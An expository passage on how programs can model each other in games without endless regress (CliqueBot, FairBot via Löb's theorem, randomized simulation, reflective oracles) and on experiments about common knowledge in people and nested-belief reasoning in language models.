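Gal and Pfeffer's rock-paper-scissors program beat all ten leading entries from an earlier competition, playing 10 matches of 3,000 rounds against each. One of them was Iocaine Powder, but Gal and Pfeffer had turned off the feature that returned it to the equilibrium strategy when it was losing. That strategy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against any opponent, no matter how many levels the opponent can reason.

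## 2004 to 2025: programs that model each other without an endless loop

A program that reasons to a fixed depth can mispredict an opponent that goes one level further, so some researchers have looked for programs that model each other without a fixed depth and still return an answer. They began with a game in which each player wants to base their choice on the other's.

### Cooperating on condition

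In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate, by giving the other something worth 2, or defect, by keeping something worth 1. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that person gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

In a 2009 blog post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what Ann should do if she and Bob can predict each other. If Bob is going to cooperate whatever she does, she should defect and take the 3. She should cooperate only if his cooperation depends on hers. But Bob reasons the same way, so he cooperates only if her cooperation depends on his, which depends on hers, and so on.

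Yudkowsky could end this regress in one case. If Ann and Bob reason alike and the problem looks the same from both sides, they will reach the same answer, and both cooperating is better than both defecting. He had no general solution for many agents with different choices. The argument from symmetry was already old when he used it. In 1988, the mathematician J. V. Howard had compared the two players to good students who reach the same answer when given the same arithmetic problem. One reader of Yudkowsky's blog post objected that no human being could have enough proof of being like another.

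### Comparing texts

Programs can get such proof by reading each other's code. Doing so also weakens the argument for defecting, which assumes Bob's choice is fixed. If Bob's program reads Ann's, changing Ann's program may change Bob's action.

But if each program runs the other to see what it does, neither ever returns an answer, just like `ann` and `bob` at the toast. The simplest way round this is to compare the texts without running anything:

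```
ann(bob's text):
    if bob's text is identical to ann's own text, return "cooperate"
    otherwise return "defect"
```

Howard and the economist R. Preston McAfee both described this kind of program in the 1980s, and later authors named it CliqueBot. If Ann submits it, Bob gets 2 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting anything else. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called programs that are best responses to each other a *program equilibrium*. He proved that program equilibria can produce any average payoffs that players could get by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In this prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1.

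Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that these equilibria are fragile. If someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other, even if the only difference is an extra space. A programmer can list other acceptable texts, but only those of programs they already know about.

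### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program that reasons about what the other one does. They call it FairBot:

```
ann(bob's text):
    search for a proof that bob, given ann's own text, returns "cooperate"
    if a proof exists, return "cooperate"; otherwise return "defect"
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program's text can be encoded as a number, so a statement about what the program returns becomes a statement about numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

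Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The outcome is harder to see in this case because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. If both programs cooperated, each would be right about the other, and if both defected, neither would have found a proof.

The argument uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose the axioms prove the statement "if *S* is provable from these axioms, then *S* is true". Then, by the theorem, they also prove *S*. So the axioms can prove this kind of statement only when they can already prove *S*, which is surprising because one might expect a good set of axioms to prove it for every *S*.

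Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof that Bob's does, and Bob's cooperates if there is a proof that Ann's does. This follows from their texts.
2. A proof of *S* would also prove that each program cooperates.
3. So if *S* is provable, both programs have the proof they need, and *S* is true.
4. The axioms are strong enough to establish the first three steps, so they prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true". By Löb's theorem, they prove *S*.
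5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The cooperation may seem to come from nowhere, but the proof of Löb's theorem shows where it comes from. It uses a statement that refers to itself, built by much the same trick that lets a program print its own text:

> *L*: If *L* is provable, then both programs cooperate.

Suppose *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the axioms also prove that *L* is provable. Combined with *L*, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and by step 3 they then do cooperate. So if *L* is provable, both programs cooperate. That statement is *L* itself, so this argument proves *L*. Therefore *L* is provable, and both programs cooperate.

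None of these steps runs either program. The proof uses only the condition written in each program's text, so neither program waits for the other. Two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, in many cases even if they search for proofs from different axioms.

They end up cooperating because they search for a proof of cooperation. If two programs instead cooperated unless they found a proof that the other defects, then by the same argument both would find such a proof and defect. The programmer's choice of what to search for determines the outcome, as Ann's starting guess did at the toast.

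An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that FairBot against itself is also a program equilibrium. Ann's program never cooperates when Bob's defects, so Bob can't get more than 2. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

### Testing the other program on a third

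FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second test partly answers Yudkowsky's regress, because it checks whether the other program's cooperation is conditional.

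The second proof needs an extra axiom. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Ruling out such a proof requires knowing that the axioms are consistent, since contradictory axioms would prove everything. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds that consistency as an axiom, but only for the second test. It then cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against unconditional cooperators.

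Barasz and colleagues found no program that was best in any satisfying sense against all opponents, which fits Anderlini's and Canning's earlier results. Ann can improve on FairBot, but she still has to consider which programs Bob might submit.

A real computer also can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that check only proofs up to a length *k*. If *k* is too small for either program to prove that the other cooperates, both defect. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that they cooperate once *k* is large enough, although one might expect each program to search in vain up to the limit and then defect.

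The method still requires programs that are easy to prove things about. Cooper and colleagues doubt that it would work with a large neural network, because proving how the network behaves is much harder than running it and may be impossible.

### A random base case

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that runs its opponent without starting an endless chain of calls. It sometimes cooperates without looking at the other program at all. If it does so with probability *e* = 0.1, it reads:

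```
ann(bob's text):
    with probability 0.1, return "cooperate"
    otherwise run bob on ann's own text and return what bob returns
```

Suppose Bob submits the same program. Ann's program probably runs Bob's, which probably runs Ann's, and so on, but each call has a 10% chance of being the last. The chain goes beyond *n* calls with probability 0.9^*n*, about 35% for ten calls and less than 0.003% for a hundred. This probability approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/0.1 = 10 calls, counting the first.

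The innermost call returns "cooperate", and every earlier call copies this result. The two programs therefore always cooperate, however long the chain is.

A level-k player also stops at a base case, but the level-0 player is imaginary. Here, the innermost call runs the program that the other player actually submitted. That program would have done the same thing in the actual game with the same random draw. Neither player has to believe that the other reasons less deeply.

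If Bob always defects, Ann does slightly worse by sometimes cooperating without looking. She cooperates 10% of the time and gets 0, and defects the other 90% of the time and gets 1, so she averages 0.9 instead of the 1 she would get by always defecting. Bob averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is still less than the 2 he would get by cooperating.

He can't do better by cooperating only in Ann's simulation either, because his program can't detect whether it is running in a simulation or in the real game. If it cooperates with probability *q*, he averages 1.2 + 0.8*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. A smaller *e* reduces Ann's loss but lengthens the chain. At *e* = 0.01, she loses only 0.01 against a defector, but two such programs need 100 calls on average.

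The table shows what each program earns on average. The last two columns show its average when paired with itself, first with an identical copy and then with a reworded version.

| Program | Against constant cooperator | Against constant defector | Against identical copy | Against reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
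| Random base case, *e* = 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

Oesterheld's program is the only one of the last three that an ordinary programmer could write in a few minutes, but it assumes that the opponent's program finishes. Cooper and colleagues restrict the programs players may submit, so that nobody can gain by deliberately submitting one that runs forever.

### What simulation can achieve with more players

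With three players, the number of calls can grow without limit. Suppose each player's program stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs both of the other players' programs. Each call then leads to 1.8 new calls on average, and the process has only an 11% chance of ever ending.

Running just one of the other programs, chosen at random, keeps the chain short but can make it unclear who is to blame. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Bob and Carol each either give 3 to all three players, themselves included, or keep 8. Ann can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Bob and Carol both give and Ann takes nothing, everyone gets 6. If Bob alone keeps the 8, he gets 11. Bringing him below 6 requires Carol to keep her 8 too and Ann to take 3 from him, which leaves him with 5. But if Ann simulates only Bob and sees him keep the 8, she can't tell whom to punish, because he may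 be punishing Carol for something she did in a simulation nested inside Ann's simulation of him.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers. Say the list begins 0.52, 0.33, 0.07, and each program counts the numbers before the first one below 0.1. Here the count is two. Ann's program then simulates everyone twice:

1. It gives them the list starting at 0.07. Their count is zero, so they act at once, without running anything.
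2. It gives them the list starting at 0.33. Their count is one, so they simulate everyone on the shorter list before acting.

Ann's program treats the results as a record of two earlier rounds and chooses its action in response. Each simulation uses a shorter list than the one before, so the nesting can't go deeper than the number of items in the original list. The simulated programs have no information about how many rounds come after theirs, just as people in a long relationship don't know which meeting will be the last.

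With a shared list, such programs can achieve any average payoffs possible in the game that give each player more than the other players could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without the list, programs based on simulation cannot always reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. They can reach all but borderline cases if each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as the gifts in the prisoner's dilemma do. Exactly which outcomes they can reach in other games is an open question.

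### Asking about probabilities

These programs work because the players want to match each other's cooperation. With the two cups, a random base case ends the chain but doesn't produce best responses. Suppose each player chooses the left cup outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs the other's program and responds to the result. The poisoner then poisons the left cup about 55% of the time, and the drinker picks it about 50% of the time. A drinker who knew this would always take the right cup. The programs miss the best response because each responds to one random run of the other instead of to the other's probabilities.

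Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagined a device that reports on those probabilities. Computer scientists use the word *oracle* for a hypothetical device that answers certain questions in a single step, even ones that no program can answer. This one takes a program and a number *p*, and says whether the program returns 1 with probability above *p*. The program in question may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows three rules for every program that is sure to finish:

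- If the probability is above *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it can give either answer and may choose at random.

The third rule prevents the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more than 50% likely to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the answer were always yes, the program would always return 0, and if it were always no, the program would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the rule allows the oracle to answer at random in that case.

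In the two-cup example, suppose the poisoner asks whether the drinker is more than 50% likely to pick the left cup, and poisons that cup if the answer is yes. The drinker asks whether the poison is more than 50% likely to be in the left cup, and picks the right cup if the answer is yes.

1. Suppose the drinker picks left more than half the time. The oracle must then tell the poisoner yes, so the left cup is always poisoned. It must also tell the drinker yes, so the drinker always picks right, which contradicts the assumption.
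2. Suppose the drinker picks left less than half the time. The same reasoning puts the poison in the right cup every time, so the drinker always picks left, which is again a contradiction.
3. The drinker therefore picks left exactly half the time. This requires random answers to the drinker, which the oracle may give only if the poison is in the left cup exactly half the time too.

Everything is consistent when each player's probability is 50%, which is the Nash equilibrium. Neither program runs the other, and each queries the oracle only once.

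### From oracle to equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues extended this to other games by turning a comparison of payoffs into a question about a coin's chance of landing heads. At the toast, Ann can write a small program that runs Bob's program once and then flips a weighted coin. The coin lands heads with probability 0.7 if he drank and 0.2 if he abstained, which are the payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If Bob drinks with probability *q*, the chance of heads is 0.2 + 0.5*q*, which is above 50% exactly when *q* is above 60%. Ann asks the oracle whether heads is more than 50% likely, and drinks if the answer is yes.

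They proved that if all the players choose in this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions reflectively. They also proved that a reflective oracle always exists, and that every equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. At the toast, one oracle makes both people drink, another makes both abstain, and a third answers yes to each of them 60% of the time. Ann no longer has to choose between these three equilibria, but only because the choice of oracle already determines which one occurs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect because that is the only equilibrium.

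This does improve on Nash's account in one way. Game theory normally starts with a list of players, but Ann's program treats Bob as part of the world, like the weather and the wine. It also explains the puzzling 60%, which comes from the oracle breaking the tie when Ann is indifferent, rather than from Ann deciding to randomize.

A computer can find the right answers for the oracle when the programs make only a limited number of queries from a finite list. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn the list into an ordinary game. Any method for finding Nash equilibria then gives the probabilities with which the oracle should answer yes.

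### A set of plans that contains its own best responses

Players who learn from experience need more than answers about one game. In the salted-cup game, any list of plans that Ann wrote down left out the one that defeated her. Kalai and Lehrer's example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that it fails if one adds tit-for-tat, the plan of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last action.

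They used a reflective oracle to build a much larger set:

1. Take a numbered list of all the programs that can flip coins and consult the oracle.
2. Some of these programs never finish. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the available actions, so that every program yields a complete plan.
3. Give each plan on the list a positive probability, and let Ann's beliefs be the resulting mixture.
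4. A program with the oracle can work out a best response to this mixture. So her best response is on the list too.

The set includes every plan that an ordinary computer could follow. It also includes plans that try to work out Ann's choice and salt that cup, but these no longer lead to a contradiction. When Ann is indifferent between the cups, the oracle can answer her at random. Bob's program can ask the oracle how likely she is to pick the left cup, but this doesn't reveal the answer she received.

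The 2016 paper also dealt with players who don't know the rules of the game. Ordinary Bayesian players may never learn them, because they avoid any action that might do permanent harm. Leike and colleagues therefore used *Thompson sampling*, in which a player occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In any game that a computer can simulate, the chance that each player is within a given margin of a best response then approaches 100%.

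No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that one can approximate a suitable oracle. The program settles the first few questions to limited precision and runs the programs they refer to for a few steps to check for contradictions. It then adds another question and more precision, and backtracks if it gets stuck. Its answers get arbitrarily close to the oracle's, but a user can't tell how close they are and so can't know when to stop. Mathematicians call an oracle that can be approximated this way *limit-computable*. The result proves that the idea is coherent but doesn't provide a usable method of prediction.

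### Players who learn without experimenting

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, later wrote that its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem was not stated or proved entirely correctly. The players in that problem know the game and don't experiment. Wyeth and colleagues constructed beliefs that cover every plan in the oracle set, and proved that such players, holding these beliefs, eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

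For the salted cups, this means that players who care almost only about the current evening end up choosing each cup about half the time. As each learns to predict the other, the two cups become equally attractive and the oracle breaks the ties, so the players randomize even though their beliefs don't require it.

Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, though it seems to. The version that Wyeth and colleagues discuss also assumes that for every random plan in the set, there is a definite plan that always picks an action the random one might well have picked. The oracle set violates this assumption because it contains a plan that, on evening *n*, checks what program number *n* would do and does the opposite. Every definite plan is somewhere on the list of programs, so it eventually picks an action that this contrary plan would never take.

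Foster and Young's result depended on private tastes drawn from a continuous range, which practically ruled out exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues allow only games that a program can describe, which excludes arbitrary tastes of this kind. The oracle also influences Ann's beliefs enough to make exact ties possible. The earlier proof therefore does not apply to these games, but Foster and Young's conclusion still holds for the players they had in mind.

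The strongest assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. Two reflective oracles can disagree, as the three oracles for the toast do, so players who consult different ones could make incompatible predictions. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Relying on a common culture seems to replace one kind of common knowledge with another, since Ann and Bob would need to have acquired the same way of settling ties before they met.

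### Agents that predict themselves

In all of this work on oracles, Ann predicts Bob but treats her own choice as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removed this separation. Each agent has beliefs about whole *universes* that include the agent itself. Ann predicts her own actions as well as her observations, and she updates her beliefs on both.

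She can then learn something about Bob from her own choices. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *r* that he runs the same program and will make the same choice, and that otherwise his choice is unrelated to hers. In the prisoner's dilemma, learning that she cooperates makes his cooperation more likely by *r*. That raises her expected payoff by 2*r*, while cooperating itself lowers it by 1, so she cooperates if *r* is above 50%. This extends Yudkowsky's argument from symmetry to cases where she is unsure whether Bob runs the same program.

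The calculation follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. In *causal decision theory*, only an action's effects matter. Ann's choice doesn't affect what Bob does here, so a causal theorist would still tell her to defect and gain 1. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows cooperation and fits systems trained to predict sequences. Those are reasons to study the theory, but they don't settle which theory is right.

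They call the stable outcomes *embedded equilibria*. In the subjective version, each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents. They prove that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an outcome. Under further conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are.

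Under the basic theorem, Ann can still make mistakes. Her predictions become accurate about what actually happens, but if she always defects, she may never learn what Bob would have done if she had cooperated. She also has to give each possible action a probability above zero beforehand, or she can't work out what to expect after taking it.

To obtain the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues start with a set of universes that includes every one a computer could simulate, and they give more probability to those with shorter descriptions. This favours similar agents from the start, because a description of a world with two identical players needs to include their program only once, which makes it shorter than a description with two unrelated programs. One version of the construction uses reflective oracles. Another uses a new device that they proved exists, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*,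 which predicts universes whose inhabitants use the same device to make predictions.

The paper draws a practical parallel with current AI models that predict their own actions together with what they observe. An engineer could build such a model and let it plan using its predictions, but the guarantee applies only if the model's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

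## 2014 to 2026: experiments on nested knowledge in people and language models

People coordinate every day, although nobody can hold an endless list in mind. According to research reviewed in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), children learn to handle beliefs about beliefs at around five to seven, and adults may reliably manage up to four orders. A chain of different people, in which Alice thinks that Bob thinks that Carol is worried, is easier to follow than one that keeps returning to the same two people, like Ann and Bob's. Since 2014, psychologists have tested whether people rely on an event being public, and what they do without one.

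### A price told in private or over a loudspeaker

Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, gave people a choice much like the one in the toast. Each participant could work alone for a guaranteed profit, or try to work with a partner for a possibly higher profit, which they would get only if the partner tried too.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the set-up. Participants were bakers deciding whether to make hot dog buns, and the butcher made hot dogs only if the price was high enough. The bakers all learned the price, but they differed in what they knew about the butcher:

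| What the baker knew | Highest order | Tried to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| The price, from a messenger | 1 | about 10% |
| Also that the butcher knew it | 2 | just under half |
| Also that the butcher knew that the baker knew it | 3 | just under half |
| The price, from a public loudspeaker | no limit | more than in the other groups |

There were four experiments with 1,033 people in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

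The second order of knowledge made a big difference, but the third made almost none. Neither is strictly enough to justify the risk. In the second row, the butcher doesn't know that the baker has heard the price, so he has little reason to expect any buns. Nearly half the bakers took the risk anyway, and more did when the price came over the loudspeaker. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a separate category, which fits these results better than the idea that people count orders of knowledge.

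The Association for Psychological Science says the participants intuitively grasped the risks and rewards. But Bolander and colleagues note that attempts to coordinate in this research did not vary with the payoffs. If that is right, the bakers weren't comparing a probability with a threshold the way Ann does at the toast.

### Coffee before nine

Bolander and colleagues asked whether people notice when they lack common knowledge. Their game, the Canteen Dilemma, resembles the email game in structure but has no messages. Ann and Bob arrive at work between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet in the canteen for coffee. Both going straight to their offices is almost as good. If only one goes to the canteen, or if anyone goes there at 9:00 or later, both do very badly.

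If Ann arrives at 8:50, Bob may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to his office. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that they are both in time, but Bob may have arrived at 8:50 and be unsure about her. Each ten minutes adds one order:

| Ann arrives at | What she knows |
|---|---|
| 8:50 | She is in time. |
| 8:40 | Both are in time. |
| 8:30 | Both know that both are in time. |
| 8:20 | Both know that both know that both are in time. |

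No arrival time is early enough to make the canteen safe. Suppose Ann goes there when she arrives at 8:30. Bob must then go when he arrives at 8:40, or they will sometimes miss each other. For the same reason, Ann must go when she arrives at 8:50, and Bob must go when he arrives at 9:00, which is too late. The argument works from any starting time, so the only plan that never fails is for both always to go to their offices.

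Being more cautious doesn't lower the risk. Suppose they agree to use the canteen up to a certain time and their offices after that. Wherever they put the limit, it separates one pair of neighbouring arrival times. The six such pairs between 8:10 and 9:10 are equally likely, so the two people miss each other in one round out of six.

The main experiment had 680 online participants, who started with a bonus of $10 and played up to ten rounds. In each round they lost part of the bonus, depending on the outcome and on how sure they said they were that the other player had made the same choice. The most confident players lost 1 cent if they met in the canteen, 2 cents if both went to the office and $9.21 if they missed each other. Two players who always went to the office, and said they were sure, would each have kept $9.80. On average, participants kept $2.36. A separate group of 122 Danish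 students played up to 30 rounds in class without pay and did only slightly better.

About half the players who arrived at 8:50 went to the canteen, as did about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40. These rates hardly changed over the rounds, even though almost half the pairs with a player arriving at 8:50 missed each other. After missing a partner, online players went to the canteen a little less often, but they then missed partners at earlier arrival times instead.

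The players' choices don't show that they couldn't follow the argument. If a player arrived at 8:40, their colleague had arrived at either 8:30 or 8:50. A colleague who arrived at 8:30 almost certainly went to the canteen, and one who arrived at 8:50 went there half the time, so the colleague went to the canteen about three times in four. The penalty for missing each other was the same in either place, which made the canteen the better choice. A player who had reasoned to the end and gone to the office would usually have been there alone, just as a reader of *Politiken* who guessed 0 would have lost.

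The players' answers after the game are better evidence. Bolander et al. asked them what time would be safe if they could have agreed on one with their colleague beforehand, which removes any doubt about how the colleague reasons. About three quarters chose a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly said that there was no such time. But the question is slightly ambiguous. If Ann and Bob agree to go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00, Ann runs no risk on days when she arrives by 8:40, so "8:40" is a defensible answer, even though the agreement fails in one round out of six.

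The players also had to say whether arriving at 8:10 would make it common knowledge that both were in time. It wouldn't, but 89% said yes. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that some may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. But they argue that a few orders of shared knowledge feel the same as common knowledge, and that this false confidence leads people to take the risk.

### A belief with 18 layers

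Neither experiment directly shows what people thought about each other's thoughts. A loudspeaker might simply prompt them to cooperate. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of corals, which release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about other corals.

They propose that people combine two abilities. People can sense that an event is public, or "out there", which gives them reason to believe every line of the list, much as Lewis described. They can also work through nested beliefs, but only for a few layers. People should then be prone to two errors. In *recursion collapse*, they lose track of the layers. In *recursion extrapolation*, they treat private knowledge, or a few orders of shared knowledge, as common knowledge.

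De Freitas and colleagues tested this by asking people about characters in stories. In one version of a story from Study 1, Edward and Sally are watering their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. In the *asymmetrical* version, Edward is alone in the garden, and Sally's roommate phones to tell her that there was a crash and that Edward saw it. Sally knows that Edward knows, but he doesn't know that she does. In a third version, each knows that the other knows, but nothing beyond that.

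Participants then used a slider to rate how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts. The simplest was that a car had crashed. The others added two, four or six *embeddings*, or layers of knowledge within the thought. With two, he thinks that Sally knows he is aware of the crash. Edward's own thought adds one to the order, so these are beliefs of order one, three, five and seven. De Freitas and colleagues kept the story on the screen and split the longer beliefs into short sentences to reduce the strain on memory.

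In the public version, the 60 people analysed were on average 87.7% certain of the crash itself, and 76.2%, 74.1% and 72.5% certain of beliefs with two, four and six embeddings. In the asymmetrical version, ratings for the nested beliefs were far lower, but still well above zero, the rating that the story justified.

The last question was about a belief with 18 embeddings, which begins "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes that I understand" and continues in the same way. Nobody can follow such a sentence, so participants chose between three commentators who all found it hard to think about. One was sure that it held however many clauses were added, another was sure that it didn't, and the third had no idea. In the public version, 63.3% agreed that the belief was justified, compared with 23.3% in the asymmetrical version.

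Study 2 used animated videos, in case people struggle with the sentences more than with the beliefs. Two guards in a library see a student spill coffee, and arrows from their eyes show what each of them sees. In the public version, they stand in the open and see each other looking. In the private version, bookshelves hide them from each other. In the first of two intermediate versions, each guard secretly spots the other watching. In the second, each also learns from security footage that the other had spotted them. Among the 57 people analysed, 89.5% thought the belief with 18 embeddings was justified in the public version, and 17.5% thought so in the private one.

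The strongest result is the large difference between public and private events, in both stories and videos. There is also good evidence that people extrapolate. In the private version, they rated the nested beliefs at 30 to 36% even though neither guard knew that the other had seen anything. Some of this may be reluctance to use the bottom of the scale. But De Freitas and Pinker made the same mistake when they designed the study. They assumed that asymmetrical information justified a belief with two embeddings, until Huang noticed the error.

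The evidence for collapse is weaker. In Study 1, ratings in the public version fell by less than four points between two and six embeddings. In Study 2, a general decline with depth did not explain a statistically significant share of the differences in people's ratings.

Both samples were small and recruited online, and the participants judged characters without having anything at stake. Someone may agree that a belief with 18 embeddings is justified but never use such a judgment when deciding how to act. The choices in the Canteen Dilemma did have consequences, but the reasons behind them have to be inferred.

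It is also odd that only 17.5% of people extrapolated from the hidden guards' knowledge, when 89% of the canteen players claimed common knowledge at 8:10. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. People may also need a few orders of knowledge before they start to extrapolate, and Ann and Bob have several at 8:10, while the hidden guards have only one.

### Language models and nested beliefs

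Researchers also give nested-belief questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots. One difficulty is that a question can mention many people's beliefs without requiring the model to track each person's separately. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone put a cake in a cupboard, and all see each other watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but anyone who knows where the cake is can answer it.

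*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by finding which event settles the answer to the question and to each shorter version of it, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. The number of different events is the question's *effective order*. The cake question has an effective order of one because everyone's belief comes from the same event. In an older test, Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four.

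Winnie Street and colleagues reported that language models match adult humans on higher-order questions. You et al. later found that no question in Street's test had an effective order above three. Ten of the 21 true statements with at least three layers of belief were about a nested mental state that the story described outright.

You and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in which every layer depends on a different event. This should also prevent models from relying on memorized answers, and the models had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models answered directly, with 200 questions at each order:

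| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33 | 42.5 | 16 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14 |

Two of the models do slightly better at the fifth order than at the fourth. This may be because the deepest belief usually goes back to one of the first events in the story, so a model that names an early location is sometimes right by luck.

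The models did much better when they could reason before answering, and their average rose to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. The low scores in the table therefore understate what these models can do, although even with reasoning they got about two in five of the deepest questions wrong.

People also struggled in a small pilot, answering 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly, but 41.7% of similar ones that allowed a shortcut. They couldn't reread the stories, so their scores aren't comparable with the models'. But the gap between people's two scores suggests that shortcuts may have inflated earlier estimates of how deeply people reason, including the figure of four orders.

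Many of the models' mistakes were correct answers to questions with fewer levels of nesting. For example, a model asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks might answer with what Amy thinks Ben thinks. On fourth-order questions, such answers made up 75% of Gemma 4 31B's errors and 50% of Qwen3-32B's, the two smaller models that You and colleagues examined more closely. This resembles recursion collapse, though the cause may be different in people.

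You and colleagues also tried dividing the work between the model and an ordinary program. The model read the story once and recorded who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. The program then looked up the answers. With reasoning turned on, this raised the average from 60.5% to 83.2% at the fourth order. When they supplied correct records for a set of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. So in these stories the nesting itself is easy to compute, as it was with Aumann's table of states, and the models' difficulty is working out from the story who knows what.

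### Language models in guessing games

The story determines the correct answer to a question about the cake. In Nagel's guessing game, a model has to predict what other players will choose, and its training data may include textbook discussions of the game. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) describes rewording the rules as a precaution, so that models are less likely to rely on published analyses. This helps only if the model doesn't recognize the game despite the new wording.

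*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed about 18, while people guessed about 37. A guess of 18 is between two and three steps from 50. Among people who average 37, the winning number is about 25, so the models took too many steps, but they still came closer than the average person. As with the students who asked for 17 shekels, the guess doesn't show how many steps the models could have taken.

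Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in six sizes and 360 combinations of settings. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning that suits the type of game, rather than working out the level from the particular game. The level depends on the model's size.

Much of the evidence for this comes from a different game, in which four players decide in each of ten rounds how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4, so a player loses 0.6 by contributing one. People usually start by contributing about half and give less as the game goes on. The Qwen models' contributions stayed level or rose, at every model size. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't cut back in a round announced as the last, when others could no longer reciprocate. A player who reasoned backwards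 from the end, as Alan does in the centipede game, would have kept every token.

This working draft covers a single family of models. Teo also cites a 2026 comparison by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which the models did stop cooperating in the last round when they knew when the game would end. Failing to account for the last round may therefore be a weakness of Qwen 2.5 rather than of language models in general. The guessing-game results are all for models older than the four in the table above.
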